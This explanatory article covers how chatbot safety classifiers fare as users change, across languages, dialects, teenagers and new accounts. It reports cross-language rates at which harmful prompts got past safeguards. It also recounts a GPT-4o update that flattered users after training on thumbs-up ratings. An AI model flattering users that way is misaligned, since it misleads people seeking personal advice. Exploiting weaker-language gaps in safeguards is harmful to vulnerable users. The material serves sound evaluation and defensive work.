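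### Checking classifiers against a second judge

Reading thousands of unflagged conversations is slow, so an operator may have a second model judge them. To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations on a scale of 1 to 5 for how likely each was to show concerning behaviour. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

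The correlation between Claude's ratings and the classifiers' flag rates was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The ratings account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. The classifiers flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% of the role-play cluster. They also missed translations of explicit text and flagged many harmless conversations about choosing a profile picture.

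Some of the role-play conversations may have broken no rules, so these flag rates aren't the same as sensitivity. A missed conversation also doesn't mean that Claude gave a harmful answer, because Claude may have refused, and Anthropic uses other classifiers that the comparison left out.

The check also depends on Claude, the second judge, whose ratings the researchers treated as correct. If new users word dangerous messages in a way that neither Claude nor the classifiers flag, the two will agree and the check will miss the failure.

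The comparison also doesn't show that a change of users caused any of these misses. The clusters group conversations rather than people, and some people may have been asking Claude to translate explicit text since its release. To attribute a failure to new users, an operator also needs to know the safeguard's sensitivity for earlier users. If it is equally low for both groups, the safeguard was already weak, and the new users only increased the number of people it doesn't protect.

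### Other languages

Language tests come close to comparing how a safeguard performs on earlier and later users, because researchers can send the same request in English and in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, warns that a classifier can do well on English tests and much worse in languages its training didn't cover.

But safeguards often carry over better than this warning suggests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to 16 models from five companies, repeating every prompt ten times. They tested the models at various randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Of these, 22 were less safe in English than in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese.

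To separate a weak safeguard from one that fails in particular languages, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model:

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ is the general robustness of model *j*, and δ is how much that robustness changes in language *L*.
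- β is the difficulty of prompt *i* in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for every model, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one prompt in that language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. A low θ therefore means a model's safeguards are weak everywhere, while a negative δ for another language means they are weaker in that language than in English.

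Grok is a clear example of a model whose safeguards were always weak. Across its 16 configurations, harmful prompts succeeded 22% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage had the lowest θ of all, and their δ was mostly positive outside English. An operator that saw harmful answers rise after Grok gained users in Bangladesh would be wrong to blame Bengali.

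DeepSeek is a better example of a model whose safeguards carried over to other languages. Harmful prompts succeeded only about 3% of the time overall, and English was its least safe language too. GPT's and Claude's safeguards tended to be weaker outside English, as the usual account predicts, though the rates at which harmful prompts succeeded, averaged over all languages, stayed between 2.3% and 6.6%.

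A model could appear safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of responses, too few to change the result. But 16 of the 22 configurations are versions of Grok, so the 22 successes are not independent. The prompts were also mostly translations of attacks written in English, so they don't test whether a model recognises a person in crisis who writes in Swahili and describes distress in a way that an English speaker wouldn't.

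### Dialects and false flags

Safeguards often flag too much, rather than too little, when users write in a dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) cites earlier studies in which moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that dialect alone can lead to disproportionate flagging, even when users never mention their race.

The problem can begin during training. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score possible answers by how well they match what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English. The gap is modest and concerns preferences in general, not safety.

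False flags can make a group look at risk when it isn't. Suppose speakers of a certain dialect grow to 20% of a chatbot's traffic, and the classifier's specificity is 97% for them and 99% for everyone else. With 200 at-risk conversations in every 100,000 and 90% sensitivity, total flags rise from 1,178 to about 1,577, although nobody new is at risk. Total flags rose to nearly the same number, 1,570, in the silent failure example, where 800 new people were in crisis and the classifier missed half of them. An operator that looked only at the number of flags could not distinguish that failure from a harmless change in dialect.

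### Younger users

Existing classifiers miss many of the risks that young people face with chatbots. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five of these classifiers on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and AI. Some came from real chats that 15 people aged 13 to 21 agreed to share, and a language model wrote the others. Reviewers judged 1,852 of the exchanges to be risky. The researchers also trained their own classifier, YouthSafe, on similar exchanges.

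| Classifier | Risky exchanges caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 93% |
| Perspective API | 23% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 91% |
| Aegis | 45% | 86% |
| Aegis, given definitions of youth risks | 66% | 84% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 88% |

OpenAI's classifier missed 95% of the risky exchanges, but 91% of its flags were correct, so a team that only checked flagged conversations would have been satisfied with it.

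Much of the gap comes from what the classifiers were built to detect. The researchers counted bad advice, manipulation and harm to learning as risks, while the standard classifiers mainly detect things like threats, hate and explicit content. YouthSafe is a retrained version of Aegis, and giving Aegis the new definitions without retraining it closed about half the gap between them. The results don't show that age itself made the classifiers fail, because the study included no older adults. The same classifiers might miss just as much manipulation and bad advice in conversations with forty-year-olds.

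YouthSafe's figures are probably too optimistic. Its training and test exchanges came from the same 15 people and the same method of writing synthetic chats. It also flagged about 21% of the harmless exchanges, which is easy to overlook because nearly two-thirds of the test exchanges were risky. In the real chats, only 23% of exchanges were risky, and at that rate about 56% of its flags would be correct, compared with 88% in the test.

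*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites a 2025 result that the best system missed about one in three risky exchanges. This is apparently the same 66% figure for Aegis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A chatbot can respond more safely if it knows that the user is a teenager. In the simulated conversations of *SAFE-Teen* (2026), chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without a prompt about teenagers' needs, and 24.9% with one. But they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and did worse on questions about diagnosis, medication and drugs when the simulated teenager pushed back. An operator can use such a prompt only for users it has identified as teenagers, so teenagers on adult accounts would not benefit.

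Some safeguards have no category for what a new group may need. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories from 17 safety classifiers, tests and policies. They could classify 144 of the definitions:

- 104 described what a model produces.
- 25 described what a user intends.
- 15 described the user's situation or the effects on the user.

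None of the 144 covered a child who reveals that another person is hurting them. Many mentioned child abuse, but only as something a model must not describe or encourage.

Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages to each of six chatbots. In one, a child asking for homework help mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. None of the 30 answers included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. When a child instead reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused to help hide it.

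Thirty answers are too few to rank the chatbots, and the two authors initially disagreed about six of the scores. But the category is missing regardless of those scores. It was already missing when most users were adults, and the omission becomes more harmful as more children use the chatbots.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to a 13-year-old:

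| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals, from about 66 prompts to 46, is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. The fall in referrals of any kind could easily be due to chance. The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On depression, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on drug use it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%.

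Other protections still worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play before and after the launch, and it generally did not explain methods of self-harm. The clinical reviewers judged that much of what it told teenagers in crisis was sound.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true if OpenAI was counting total displays. For example, if ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of 1,000 crisis conversations and later in 23% of 1,500, the number of displays would rise from 330 to 345, although a teenager in crisis would be less likely to see one. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT names a hotline.

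*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, quotes OpenAI's further objection that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. That concerns alerts to parents, so it doesn't explain the missing hotlines. The article notes that Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

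The test doesn't show that new users made a safeguard fail. The testers kept the prompts and accounts as similar as they could, so the differences probably came from the product. The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds. Before the launch, ChatGPT already gave no resource of any kind in 23% of the cases. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental-health conditions that affect young people. A recent change in one chatbot's users is unlikely to have caused such a widespread weakness.

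The dispute does show one way a safeguard can work worse for newcomers. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protections, but weaker ones than in teen mode. The institute tested its adult-registered accounts for only seven days, so it may have stopped too early to see them switch to teen mode. But a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult would also have only the weaker protections during that time.

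Parental alerts may have a similar weakness. During its main tests, the institute received four alerts, all for accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks, and none for more than a dozen new accounts. It concludes that alerts depend on an account's history, while OpenAI blames the delay in linking accounts. If the institute is right, the safeguard would protect a smaller share of teenagers whenever many new ones joined, even if they wrote the same way as earlier ones.

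### Personal advice and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update also shows that its tests had not kept up as users increasingly asked for personal advice, a use OpenAI says was not a primary focus at the time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but no release test measured whether the model was too eager to please. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

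Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive reactions in its user trial. User approval is a poor safeguard against flattery, because someone who asks whether to stop speaking to their family may give a thumbs-up to an answer that simply agrees with them.

OpenAI attributes the problem to training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The old and new models served the same users a few days apart, so a change in how people used the model can't have caused the sudden change in answers. The change in use probably made the consequences worse, because flattery does more harm in advice about a marriage than in help with a spreadsheet.

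OpenAI doesn't say that its tests contained no personal advice, and it doesn't report how often the update gave bad advice. So the case is good evidence that a company's tests can fall behind what people use its product for, but not that an unchanged safeguard stopped working on new users.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals had a better-measured case in 2020, when the pandemic changed their patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff about patients who may have sepsis. They compared the figures from three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those from three weeks after:

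| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed patients who were healthier on average. Even if none of these patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from an increase in the number of alerts.

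Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their study doesn't show that the model became less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even correct alerts could have led staff to the wrong treatment, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The study is strong evidence that new patients can quickly change how much work a safeguard creates.

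The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. The nurses could notice the problem because the alerts interrupted their work. If the model had instead failed to flag a new kind of patient, they would have had fewer interruptions and less reason to complain.

### Reweighting old tests

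An operator can often predict how a change in the mix of users will affect a safeguard before it labels any new conversations. It takes the safeguard's sensitivity for each group from an old test and weights it by the group's current share of at-risk conversations:

$$\text{expected sensitivity}=\sum_g \text{share}(g)\times\text{sensitivity}(g)$$

Suppose an old test contains 1,000 at-risk conversations, 900 from adults and 100 from teenagers. The classifier catches 92% of the adults' conversations and 72% of the teenagers', or 90% overall. If teenagers now write 60% of the at-risk conversations, the expected sensitivity is

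$$0.4\times92\%+0.6\times72\%=80\%$$

The new estimate is less precise than the old one because it depends mostly on the 100 conversations from teenagers. Its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the original mix.

Reweighting cannot help with a group missing from the old test. If the 1,000 conversations had all come from adults, the operator would have no sensitivity figure for teenagers to put in the formula. In the silent failure example, an operator whose tests covered only earlier users would get 90% whatever weights it used, even though the true figure had fallen to 58%.

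An operator can also get the current shares wrong by taking them from flagged conversations, which leave out everyone the classifier missed. In the same example, new users write 80% of the at-risk conversations but only 69% of the ones the classifier catches. Even if the operator knew the true sensitivity for both groups, it would estimate the overall sensitivity at 62%, when it is actually 58%.

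Reweighting also assumes that each group still behaves as it did in the test. If the teenagers in the old test were seventeen and the newcomers are thirteen, the 72% may be far too high. Smaller age bands would help only if the old test included thirteen-year-olds.

A statistical model can sometimes predict which prompts an AI model will answer safely in a language that hasn't been tested. Zhang and colleagues left one language at a time out of their data and made these predictions for it. Given one safe and one unsafe response, their statistical model ranked the safe one as more likely to be safe about 87.5% of the time, compared with 94% in its main test. They could do this because they had sent the same prompts in the other languages. An operator could use such predictions to decide which languages to test first, but not to skip the testing.

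### Fresh labels from every group

Having people label a sample of new users' conversations is the only direct way to learn whether a safeguard works for those users. The sample has to include conversations the safeguard did not flag, and it should be large enough to measure each group separately.

This can take less work when the new group has a high rate of at-risk conversations. Suppose new users write 20,000 of every 100,000 conversations, including the 800 new at-risk ones. Reviewers would have to read about 625 of the new users' conversations to find 25 at-risk ones, which is usually enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from one of 90%. For the earlier users, with 200 at-risk conversations in 80,000, they would have to read about 10,000 to find as many. An operator that recently tested the safeguard on earlier users can skip most of that work, as long as neither the safeguard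 nor those users' behaviour has changed.

A classifier trained on one group's language can also reduce the labelling needed in others. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones and trains a safety classifier on 13 widely used languages drawn from these groups. It uses translations of existing training examples, so it doesn't need new labels in every language. This could help if a chatbot suddenly becomes popular in a country whose language the developer has never tested. But translated examples reflect the original writers' concerns, so the developer would still need to check real conversations from that country.

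Collecting real conversations from vulnerable people is difficult. For YouthSafe, Yu and colleagues obtained parents' consent and each teenager's agreement, and let the teenagers choose what to share. This respects their privacy but probably leaves out the conversations they found most embarrassing or frightening. An operator already has such conversations, but would need to strictly limit which staff can read them.

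A new label is also of little use without a suitable response, so before switching one on, an operator has to decide what the chatbot should do when it applies. Egal and Taskin point out that the classifiers they examined exist to block, filter or refuse. Blocking a child's message about being hurt would make things worse, and alerting the parent who hurt them could too. A sensitive classifier would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints such as "my dad yelled at me". The chatbot could instead ask an open question about what happened, which would do little harm if the classifier was wrong.

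After retraining a safeguard for new users, the operator should test it again on the earlier ones, in case it now works less well for them. HaloGuard's developers check for this kind of side effect with about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. If a new version catches more harmful prompts in English but wrongly flags more harmless ones in the multilingual test, they change the mix of training data. An operator could do the same with teenagers and adults, or any other groups for which it has labelled conversations.
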